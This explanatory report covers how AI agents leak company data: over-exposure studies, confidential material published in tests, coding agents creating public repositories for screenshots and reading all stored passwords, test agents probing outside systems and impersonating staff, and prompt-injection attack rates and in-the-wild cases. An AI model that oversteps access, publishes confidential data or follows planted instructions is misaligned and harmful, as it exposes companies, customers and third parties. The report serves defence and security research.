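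When a company installs a product with memory or cooperating agents, the harmful note or ticket usually does not exist yet. The company can still examine how the product would handle one by checking whether saved notes enter the system prompt, which agents can recruit each other, and whose permissions they use when they do. ServiceNow's customers could have found the risky defaults this way.

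## Leaks with no outside attacker

An agent can leak data even when nobody has planted malicious instructions for it to read. Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent to email a courier that an order is ready, with the order number and the customer's name and address. The agent looks up the customer, and the database returns the whole record, including a phone number and a payment card number. The agent then includes the whole record in the delivery notice, so the courier receives the card number. The employee was allowed to see the record and to email the courier, and the context window contains no malicious instruction to detect.

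This is over-exposure, in which an agent passes a tool or recipient more data than the task requires. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define it for data that reaches a third party:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved, and D_trans is the part of it that the agent sent. D_int is what the user asked the agent to send, and D_nec is what the task requires but the user did not mention. The backslash means "except for". In the courier's case, the order number, name and address belong to D_int. The phone number belongs to D_nec if the courier needs it to make the delivery. This leaves only the card number in D_OE.

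Lin and colleagues judge each data transfer against the current request, so a general consent clause in a service's terms does not make a disclosure acceptable. They attribute inappropriate disclosures partly to tools, which tend to return whole records because this makes them useful for many tasks. They also attribute them to language models, which are poor at determining what should stay private in a given situation, even when they can identify a particular item as sensitive.

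### Looking for over-exposure with AgentRaft

Random test requests seldom reveal over-exposure, because the agent has to fetch sensitive data with one tool and then send something out with another. Lin and colleagues built a testing program, AgentRaft, that first maps an agent's functions in a call graph. An arrow joins one function, such as "read file", to another, such as "send email", if the first can supply data that the second needs. AgentRaft discards pairs with incompatible data types, then uses a language model to discard compatible pairs that make no sense together. It then lists every route, without loops, from a function that retrieves the user's data to one that sends data to a third party.

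For each route, the program takes artificial files or contacts and decides which fields the user will ask to send. A language model then writes the request as an ordinary task. The data the user intends to send is therefore known before the agent starts. AgentRaft runs the agent, records what each tool receives and returns, and uses a language model to recognise retrieved data that the agent has reworded.

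For each extra field that reached the third party, three models then vote on whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without it. A field that was relevant but unnecessary counts as over-exposed. In the office scenario, the vote produced 4 false alarms and missed 3 over-exposed fields, while the same models judging alone produced 8 to 22 false alarms and missed 16 to 22 fields.

To choose realistic tools, Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 from MCP.so, a marketplace for MCP tools. They built four test agents, for office work, software development, social platforms and data analysis, with 233 functions in total. AgentRaft tested each of 474 routes with five requests and reported a route if any of the five leaked data. Human annotators confirmed 295 of the 319 reported routes, a precision of 92.5%. At least 62% of the 474 routes tested leaked data at least once.

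Precision does not measure how many leaks the program missed, and the researchers give no overall figure because nobody can list every request a user might make. AgentRaft found 75 of 76 known leaking routes with 150 requests, while requests written without the map found at most 9. But AgentRaft had already found those 76 routes in the first experiment, so the result shows how quickly it can find them again. The benchmark omits any leak that AgentRaft cannot find, and there are probably some, because its maps lacked 67 of the 720 connections that the annotators had identified.

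Lin and colleagues also ran five existing agents in the same test environment. All five used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so differences in their results come from the software around the model. The table shows the share of requests that led to over-exposure, counting only runs in which the agent followed the intended route.

| Agent | Office work | Software development | Social platforms | Data analysis | All |
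|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15.7% | 2.2% | 27.8% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Hermes | 39.7% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| OpenClaw | 21.4% | 21.5% | 65.1% | 3.7% | 30.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 55.3% | 24.1% | 41.1% | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Codex | 47.9% | 29.9% | 46.5% | 2.3% | 33.6% |

Claude Code leaked about a third as often as Codex when both used the same model and tools. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents differ in how much retrieved text they keep, summarise or forward. Developers can change this handling without waiting for a better model. But the comparison doesn't show which product leaks less as sold, because Claude Code normally runs on Claude and Codex on OpenAI's models.

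In the runs where an agent leaked data, about 80% of the fields it sent were neither requested nor necessary, and these included login secrets and customers' personal data in bulk. Annotators inspected only representative examples from this experiment, so some of the reported leaks are probably false alarms. The overall leak rate of 26% is also not an estimate for everyday work, because every request in the test required the agent to send something to a third party and the researchers had deliberately mixed sensitive fields into the data.

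The method is suited to checking an agent before a company deploys it. The map alone shows which sensitive sources connect to an outside recipient, but the company must rebuild it when someone adds or changes a tool. Blocking the card number as the agent sends it is a separate task, and provenance labels are one possible way to do it.

A company that chose a model by how well it completes tasks would learn little about what the model will disclose. UKP Lab, a research group in Darmstadt, tested agents in scenarios based on contextual integrity, the idea that information suitable for one setting may be unsuitable for another. Among agents that scored above 75% for task completion, leak rates ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's leak rate was comparatively low, mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time.

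### The Cyberhaven publishing test

AgentRaft's requests specified what to send. Office requests are often vaguer, so the agent has to decide what to include. Cyberhaven, a data security company, tested such a case in November 2026. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a simulated marketing department in which agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. They could use internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data, and the confidential documents were marked as such.

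商傳媒 reports that confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs with DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, even though the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. The three models with downloadable weights (DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Qwen) leaked in 57 of 60 runs, and in 16 of those they made entire confidential files public. These figures imply that Claude and GPT-6.1 together leaked in 30 of 40 runs, a lower rate but still too high for business use.

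The agents often noted during the task that material was confidential and then published information from it, so ignorance is unlikely to explain many of the leaks. 商傳媒 attributes them to models prioritizing a complete report over protecting the data. That fits the results, but a test of outcomes cannot establish why a model wrote a particular sentence. An agent might also have applied "confidential" to the original document but not to a sales figure taken from it.

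Cyberhaven also examined what happened when agents asked for permission. The simulated user always told them to use their own judgement, so it could never prevent a leak. A careful human might have done better, but in 69 of the 87 leaks the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied at all. Even a perfect reviewer who only answered the agent's questions could therefore have prevented at most 18 leaks. That limit would not apply if the publishing software itself stopped every publication and showed a person the full text, because the reviewer would not depend on the agent to point out the problem.

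Software scored the runs, and people reviewed 29 of them. The reviewers confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's exact classification in 26. This is decent evidence that the software did not greatly exaggerate the number of leaks, although with a sample of 29, a false alarm rate of up to about 10% is still plausible.

The larger uncertainty is how far the result applies elsewhere, because Cyberhaven tested one simulated company and one task. The agent had both confidential files and permission to publish on the open web, a combination many companies would not allow. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the result, since it announced a product called Agentic Data Security on 5 November, the same month as the test (Cyberhaven, 2026). The experiment did not include this product, so although the 87% is evidence of a problem, it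 doesn't show that the product solves it.

### PixelLeak

The same pattern has appeared in real companies. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that developers at over 300 organisations exposed more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub through their AI agents. Corvin (2026) puts the number of organisations at 343 in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*. The organisations include a leading AI developer, a Fortune 500 travel company and several companies that sell AI security.

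In each case Glow investigated, a developer had asked a coding agent to show that a visual change worked, and the colleagues reviewing the change needed screenshots. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents work through a text-only command line that had no equivalent. Some agents therefore put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them, not just the reviewers.

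Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5 and a toy version of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that the project was private and that GitHub would not display images stored there to reviewers. It concluded that the images had to go elsewhere and openly reported its solution: "so I created a new public repo". This met every stated requirement. The developer had not said that the screenshots should stay inside the company, probably because a human colleague would have assumed it.

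Some of the images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a repair to a billing screen published billing records for a utility company. A financial services firm exposed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. At a software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the practice as a skill to use on every development task. Together they published more than 1,000 images and videos, and some of these revealed features that the vendor was not due to release for weeks or even months.

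The manufacturer did not notice because its agent ran on the employee's laptop and put the images in the employee's personal GitHub account, outside the part of GitHub that the company monitored. The images were still online when Glow made contact. Like this one, 93% of the cases involved repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. Glow also warns that scanners that look for secrets in repositories read text, not pictures, so they might have missed a billing record in a screenshot even if the company had audited the right account.

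The individual cases and the reproduction are stronger evidence than Glow's total, which may include some images that people chose to publish. Glow also sells security for AI on company devices. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots. At several large organisations the agent had found the tool on its own, but it is unclear whether the agent or a person chose it at the others.

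*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports Glow's advice that security teams should configure coding agents so that they cannot work unattended. This would help if the person watching noticed the word "public" in a request to create a repository. It seems more dependable to let agents post only to the company's own private repositories, because they then cannot leak screenshots this way, however the developer words the task. GitHub could also give agents a private way to attach images, so that they would not need to host them elsewhere.

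### Passwords and saved approvals

Agents can also expose data by reading too much. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead. These are settings shared between programs, and developers often store passwords in them. The assistant exposed live passwords for production systems, which a company's customers and staff rely on, and access tokens for human resources software. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

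The assistant needed one setting but retrieved all of them, which is the customer record problem at an earlier stage. If the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever the agent reads also goes to the provider. By Lin and colleagues' definition, this counts as over-exposure only if the provider is a third party outside the user's trust, and a company with a suitable contract may consider the provider trusted. The company should still replace the passwords, because they may remain in conversation records and the agent could copy them elsewhere.

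Some of these copies become public. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about an action, the software records the approval in a settings file on the developer's machine. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched public repositories and found 1,122 secrets in such files. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents.

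In this case, the surrounding software stored sensitive text in a project folder that later became public. The leak did not require a bad decision about disclosure by the model, so a better model would not fix it. The usual fix is to keep secrets out of the stored text and exclude the file from what developers publish. Any secret that has already been public needs replacing.

### Agents under test that reached real companies

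In the cases described so far, the agent leaked its own company's data. During 2026, agents in safety and security tests also reached the systems of companies that had no part in the tests. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) covers several of these incidents. The Anthropic models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness at a company that Meta did not name.

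Little is publicly known about what data these models reached. When EDRM wrote in August, Meta had confirmed the intrusion but not a press report that the model had also altered the company's internal environment. Meta had not released a full incident report either, so outsiders could not judge how much the model had seen or whether the affected company had noticed before someone told it.

According to 商傳媒, the American start-up Trajectory Labs was testing an agent running Gemini 4 Argon when the agent went looking for the answer to a mathematical problem that did not exist. It sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours to the systems of Epoch AI, a research organisation. It also tried to break into a database, probed for administrators' credentials and impersonated a member of staff. These attempts do not establish that the agent obtained any data. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests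 that were not fully isolated.

Epoch AI had a good chance of noticing, since ordinary security monitoring checks for tens of thousands of requests in an afternoon and repeated attempts to sign in as someone else. The manufacturer in PixelLeak had no comparable signal, because its agent used permitted access and uploaded a few pictures.

Anthropic first described its incidents as an operational failure, not a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It also said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The second account seems more complete, because a mistake in setting up a test can explain how a model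 reached someone else's system but not why it carried on.

### Attack, insider error or neither

For the affected company, the test incidents belong in the same category as attacks, because it has to work out what the agent saw and changed, just as it would after a human intrusion. The law is less clear. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by 商傳媒, points out that the American computer crime statute focuses on human intent, which is hard to apply when an agent does something nobody asked for.

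The courier's email and the PixelLeak screenshots look more like insider error. An employee who sends the wrong attachment also has legitimate access and means no harm, and the company responds in much the same way, by asking the recipient to delete the data, replacing any exposed passwords and telling the people affected.

Companies reduce employee error largely through training and warnings, which work because people remember them. Udinmwen, however, describes agents as lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. In PixelLeak, the software vendor's agents retained the mistake from one task to the next. When an employee posts one screenshot publicly, a dozen colleagues are also unlikely to be doing the same on every task a week later. And an employee who noted that a board paper was confidential and then published its contents would probably face questions about misconduct,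 but the idea of misconduct makes little sense for a model.

These leaks are worth testing for separately because a test that only plants malicious instructions cannot measure how an agent behaves when there are none. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, observe that much earlier research on leaks from agents focused on prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. They instead evaluated agents on 12 realistic tasks with harmless requests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* lists similar work, including an agent that handles refunds and one that publishes content while keeping some files private.

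A rule against moving private data to a public place would have stopped both PixelLeak and Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, although only the GitHub attack involved a stranger's instructions. The courier leak is harder to prevent with a rule like this, because the shop wants the agent to send the courier some customer data, just not the card number.

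## Success rates in tests and attacks seen in practice

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that succeed. It gives a company some idea of what would happen if someone attacked its agent, but it doesn't measure how many people are trying. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the instructions themselves and arranged for the agent to read them. A criminal has to do both, usually without knowing how the victim's agent is set up. A 10% success rate in a test therefore doesn't mean that one company in ten loses data. As of December 2026, the test results look much worse than the public record of real thefts.

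### What a success rate depends on

Studies define a successful attack differently. Lan and colleagues counted any request that reached their server when measuring P(egress), while Naik and colleagues counted only runs in which the correct data arrived. The same agent could appear much more vulnerable under the first definition than under the second.

Success rates also depend on the agent's tools, so a low rate in one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reports results from the system card (a developer's own account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

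AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, has agents carry out 97 tasks using simulated mail, chat, travel and banking tools. The researchers combined these tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents of that year, and 8% of the time when a separate detector screened what the tools returned.

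In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used the AgentDojo benchmark to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet with attacks developed for that model. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The model had not changed, so the earlier figure mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were. Developers can also train models against published attacks, so a low attack success rate on an old benchmark is even harder to interpret.

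In AgentDojo's tests, the detector made agents less useful because it raised too many false alarms, but several other defences slightly improved performance on ordinary tasks. These results only partly support Freestone's claim, which cites the benchmark, that defences which stop attacks also make agents much less useful.

Public competitions are one way to keep attacks current, since participants can try something else when an attempt fails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition for indirect prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan worked on it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes that test AI models.

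### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker can usually try more than once, because an email costs almost nothing to send. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of making an agent leak data, the chance of at least one leak after 100 emails is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

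But tries are rarely independent. Suppose an attack always works on one of an agent's 100 tasks and never works on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times on every task still succeeds on only one of them, because every try on a given task has the same outcome.

Real agents fall between these extremes, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 attempts. In Anthropic's test without safeguards, it reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, about what eight independent attempts would give, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%, still far too high for an agent that handles confidential data without supervision.

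Tries can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, who may learn from each refusal, as Cato's researchers did with Copilot. The fiftieth try then has better odds than the first, and the total chance of success can exceed what the formula predicts from the first try's rate. The 63% figure illustrates how small rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular company. If an attacker sends one email to 100 employees whose agents all run the same model behind the same filter, the most likely outcomes may be that nearly all the agents resist it or that many fail.

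### Figures for current models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. The table shows 11 of the 22 models, all run at medium effort.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin (percentage points) |
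|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
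| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but those among the leading models are less certain. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap heavily, so the test gives little reason to prefer one over the other. The table does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

Every published rate is a multiple of 1/210, which is consistent with 42 attack cases run five times each. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successes, which could all have come from one case. The margins of error are about as wide as they would be if every run were independent, so they are too narrow if the five runs of a case tend to have the same result.

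These figures are also not leak rates, because PromptArmor counts ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems as well as data theft, and an agent might resist one kind of attack better than another. The company studies and sells protection against such attacks, and it presents high success rates as one of the benchmark's strengths. Aiming for high success rates is sensible in a test meant to find weaknesses, but it makes the overall average of 34.9% (for the 21 models tested before Gemini 4 Carbon) a poor guide to an ordinary attacker's chances.

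According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI added its own prompt-injection test results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August. Direct attacks written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in content the agent processes, succeeded on average in 3.77% of cases against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. Only the indirect figures are relevant to a company whose agent reads strangers' email.

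Sol's indirect rate is 3.77% in OpenAI's test and 33.3% in PromptArmor's. The tests used different attacks, tasks and goals, so the gap doesn't show that either company measured badly. A percentage means little apart from the test that produced it, so a buyer should not compare one developer's card with another's.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the risk depends heavily on what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, an attacker with 200 tries would nearly always fail. If it is the chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent, at least one would succeed in 56% of scenarios.

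In the same card, however, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable overall to its earlier models in resisting attacks on agents, although Mythos 5 had the best result until then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The card for the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). PromptArmor's 10.0% figure for Fable 5.2 comes from outside Anthropic, but from a different kind of test.

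### Instructions planted on the web

Real attacks are harder to count than test results. A malicious instruction planted on a web page becomes an attempted attack only when an agent reads it, and a theft only when the agent has data worth taking and sends it to the attacker. Several research teams searched the web in 2026, and nearly everything they counted was planted instructions, not attempts or thefts.

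In April, Google reported on its search for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Google used software to find known phrases, its Gemini model to classify the purpose of the matching text, and people to check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. The number classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

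This figure, now the best known on the subject, is a relative increase and would be the same whether the count had risen from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The malicious category also includes attempts to delete files. Google found only a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data, and these were crude. Its researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet applied that research at scale.

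In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. They checked the matches and found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Fewer than half of the matches were real, because many pages quote such phrases to explain them.

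In about 81% of these cases, the site's own operator had placed the instruction. Operators often want to disrupt or detect bots that copy their content, so a large share of the instructions found in these surveys is closer to a defense against copying than to an attack on a company. The most common template is only a request for random numbers. Across a larger collection that included two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections.

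Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to test whether models would obey the instructions. They gave thirteen models web pages containing the instructions, in four formats. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. The task was to summarise a page and the instructions were mostly crude, so these figures measure obedience but provide little evidence about data theft.

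A search for known phrases misses instructions written like ordinary work requests, such as those in the EchoLeak email. Neither survey covers mailboxes, shared drives or support tickets, and Google notes that Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The web counts may therefore miss the attacks that matter most to companies.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases of prompt injection on live sites, one of which sought confidential information about a company. Across Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%). The most professional case was a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on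 a real ad-checking system.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found, including one designed to obtain a secret access key. At least one of the ten sites is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two totals would count it twice. Sewani concludes that in every case a "real-world action executes", but the article shows only the planted text, not an agent following it.

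Sewani also takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. That is possible, but the widespread templates in Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest that site owners copy instructions from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Freestone goes well beyond this evidence by writing that the two companies had reported attacks on working AI systems that resulted in stolen data. Freestone's other examples are GrafanaGhost, a flaw in the AI assistant of the monitoring product Grafana, and similar flaws in products from Salesforce and Google. These flaws, which security researchers found and disclosed, prove that theft was possible, as EchoLeak and ReLeak do. Nobody has reported criminals using EchoLeak or ReLeak.

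### Tools for sale

Criminals are at least preparing attacks. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools sold on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Some of the sample instructions are for an agent to send out spreadsheets or financial data, so they target company data far more directly than those on most of the web pages Google found.

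Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the attacker's text even if the employee never accepted the invitation.

An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not that the product works. Proofpoint considers it debatable whether an agent would act on the text in one of the sample PDFs, given where the tool had put it. The company had not seen criminals use such hidden instructions regularly or at large scale, and suggests that they have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought the tools wider attention in August, but it draws on Proofpoint's research and so isn't independent evidence.

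### Two confirmed thefts from 2025

In August 2025, two large thefts of company data involving AI products came to light within days of each other. The AI's role differed greatly between them.

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to other business software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Each company had authorised the connection through OAuth, so Drift's systems held a token that gave access to that company's data. An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account in the spring, moved from there to Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

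Between 8 and 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the records for passwords and access keys. Google's investigators counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data. Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint were among the victims, which suggests that even security companies had not treated a website chat tool as a serious risk. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

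The model behind the chat agent played no part in this theft. The intruder used the agent's stolen access tokens and planted no instructions for the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the theft. Stealing tokens from a supplier to reach its customers was already an established technique. The newer element was that hundreds of companies had given one AI chat service lasting access to their customer records.

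On 26 August 2025, attackers who had stolen a publishing token released versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software, that contained ordinary malware. These versions stayed available for about five hours. When a developer installed one, the malware searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to a public repository in the developer's own GitHub account. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 such repositories. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

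The malware also looked for AI coding assistants on the computer, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it instructed the assistant to search for files worth stealing, with the usual permission requests switched off. This use of an agent that the victim had installed and signed in to was new.

The assistant gave the attackers a flexible search that they did not have to program, but no additional access, since the malware already ran with the developer's rights and could open the same files. The search was unreliable because some assistants refused. The malware's ordinary code collected many of the credentials without any help, so the theft would have been serious even on a computer with no AI assistant. A company could have prevented the assistant's role in the theft by making its permission checks impossible for another program to switch off, but the company would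 still have had to replace every stolen password.

Most of the tests measure attacks in which an outsider's text leads a company's agent to send data out, and neither theft happened that way. Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint and Proofpoint name no company that lost data through such an attack. The postmark-mcp connector stole real email, but without misleading the model. Accidental leaks have more known victims, since Glow alone found screenshots from more than 300 organisations.

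The lack of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed the thefts. The Drift intruder exported records in bulk and deleted some traces, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could work out what had been stolen. The Nx attackers posted their stolen data publicly. An agent that reads one planted email and sends out one contract leaves much less evidence.

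## Why existing security models miss these leaks

Suppose a stranger's email leads the purchasing manager's agent to send one supplier contract to an outside address. The company has mail filters, identity checks, data loss prevention (DLP), endpoint monitoring, behaviour analytics and a central log. All of them can work as intended without raising an alarm, because each relies on an assumption about theft that doesn't hold when an agent does the reading and sending.

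### Control by control

The email first reaches the mail filter, which is designed on the assumption that danger lies in something the recipient opens or follows, such as an attachment or a link. In their model of EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral assume that the email passes the company's mail security because it is only text, with no malware attached. An employee could ignore such a message if it seemed odd, but an agent may act on the text alone. Web filters rate sites by reputation, so they did not help against SearchLeak, which used a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Both kinds of filter still catch forged senders, known malware and fraudulent pages.

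Identity checks pass because the manager's account is allowed to open both the mailbox and the contract. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the American standards agency, describes users making the problem worse by sharing their passwords with agents or running agents under their own accounts on their own machines. The company's systems then cannot distinguish the user from the agent. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A company could then give the agent less access than its user has, but the mail server still could not identify whose words had prompted a request.

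MITRE D3FEND's *Data from AI Services* warns that attackers can exploit agents connected to data sources that users cannot open directly. An identity check can prevent this if it covers the rights of the person asking as well as the agent's. It is harder to tell whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources, an open question that Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put to the public for NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Permissions usually apply to individual items, not to what someone can conclude from them. An employee might be allowed to see travel calendars, room bookings and legal invoices, and an agent that put them together could reveal a planned acquisition.

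DLP software can catch sensitive content only if the content keeps a recognisable form and leaves through a channel the software monitors. Language models routinely reword text. A sentence such as "the Leeds plant closes in March" contains no card number or confidentiality label, and may share no phrase with the board paper it came from. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness when employees or malware upload company documents to AI services. Rules miss reworded text, while models that judge meaning raise more false alarms. The paper also cites Cyberhaven's finding that 34.8% of the data employees submitted to AI tools was sensitive. Cyberhaven sells data protection and so has an interest in a high figure, but even at half that rate, a rule against sending sensitive data to AI services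 would interrupt ordinary work throughout the day.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software is still the control most likely to have caught the email in which a shop's agent sent a courier a customer's whole record, because the record included a card number, which has a fixed format, and DLP software monitors company email. It would probably not have flagged the customer's phone number.

Endpoint monitoring is designed to catch theft by suspicious programs. When the agent runs on a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, there may be no such program on the employee's laptop. A coding agent does run on the laptop, but it opens files, starts other programs and contacts servers as part of its normal work. In PixelLeak, the agents uploaded pictures to GitHub, which developers use constantly. Endpoint monitoring had a better chance of catching the Nx malware, an ordinary malicious program that used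 an AI assistant. It could also watch for programs that rewrite an agent's settings or memory, as one did in MemoryTrap.

Behaviour analytics needs a stable baseline, which an agent may not have. NIST describes agents that work faster and at a larger scale than people, and that try unpredictable paths towards a goal. The manager's agent might open four messages on Monday and four hundred on Tuesday because the manager asked a broader question. The company can investigate a false alarm each time, or raise the threshold until four hundred messages look normal. Either way, the theft of one contract stays below the threshold. Very large volumes still stand out, as with the flood of requests that an agent under test sent to Epoch AI. An agent with one narrow job, such as matching invoices to orders, may even have a steadier baseline than an employee.

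Investigators of a suspected theft would check the logs to find out who caused it, but the logs show only that the manager's account received an email, opened a contract and sent a message. NIST warns that agents acting under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded against them. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's description of an industry risk list, calls this an "attribution gap". A separate account for the agent would correct the name in the log. But a passage in the context window caused the theft, and an ordinary access log doesn't record what the model had read when it chose its tool call. The logs do show which files an account opened and when, so a company can put an upper limit on the loss.

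| Control | Assumption | What an agent changes | What the control still catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and web filters | Danger lies in files, links or bad domains | Plain text can be enough, and trusted sites can carry data out | Forged senders, malware, fraudulent pages |
| Identity checks | An authorised account acts for its owner | A stranger's text can direct an authorised account | Stolen passwords, requests beyond the account's rights |
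| DLP | Sensitive content keeps its form and uses a watched channel | The model rewrites content, and some requests leave from a provider's servers | Card numbers, access keys and labelled files in company mail |
| Endpoint monitoring | Theft involves a suspicious program | The program is an approved agent, or runs elsewhere | Ordinary malware, tampering with an agent's files |
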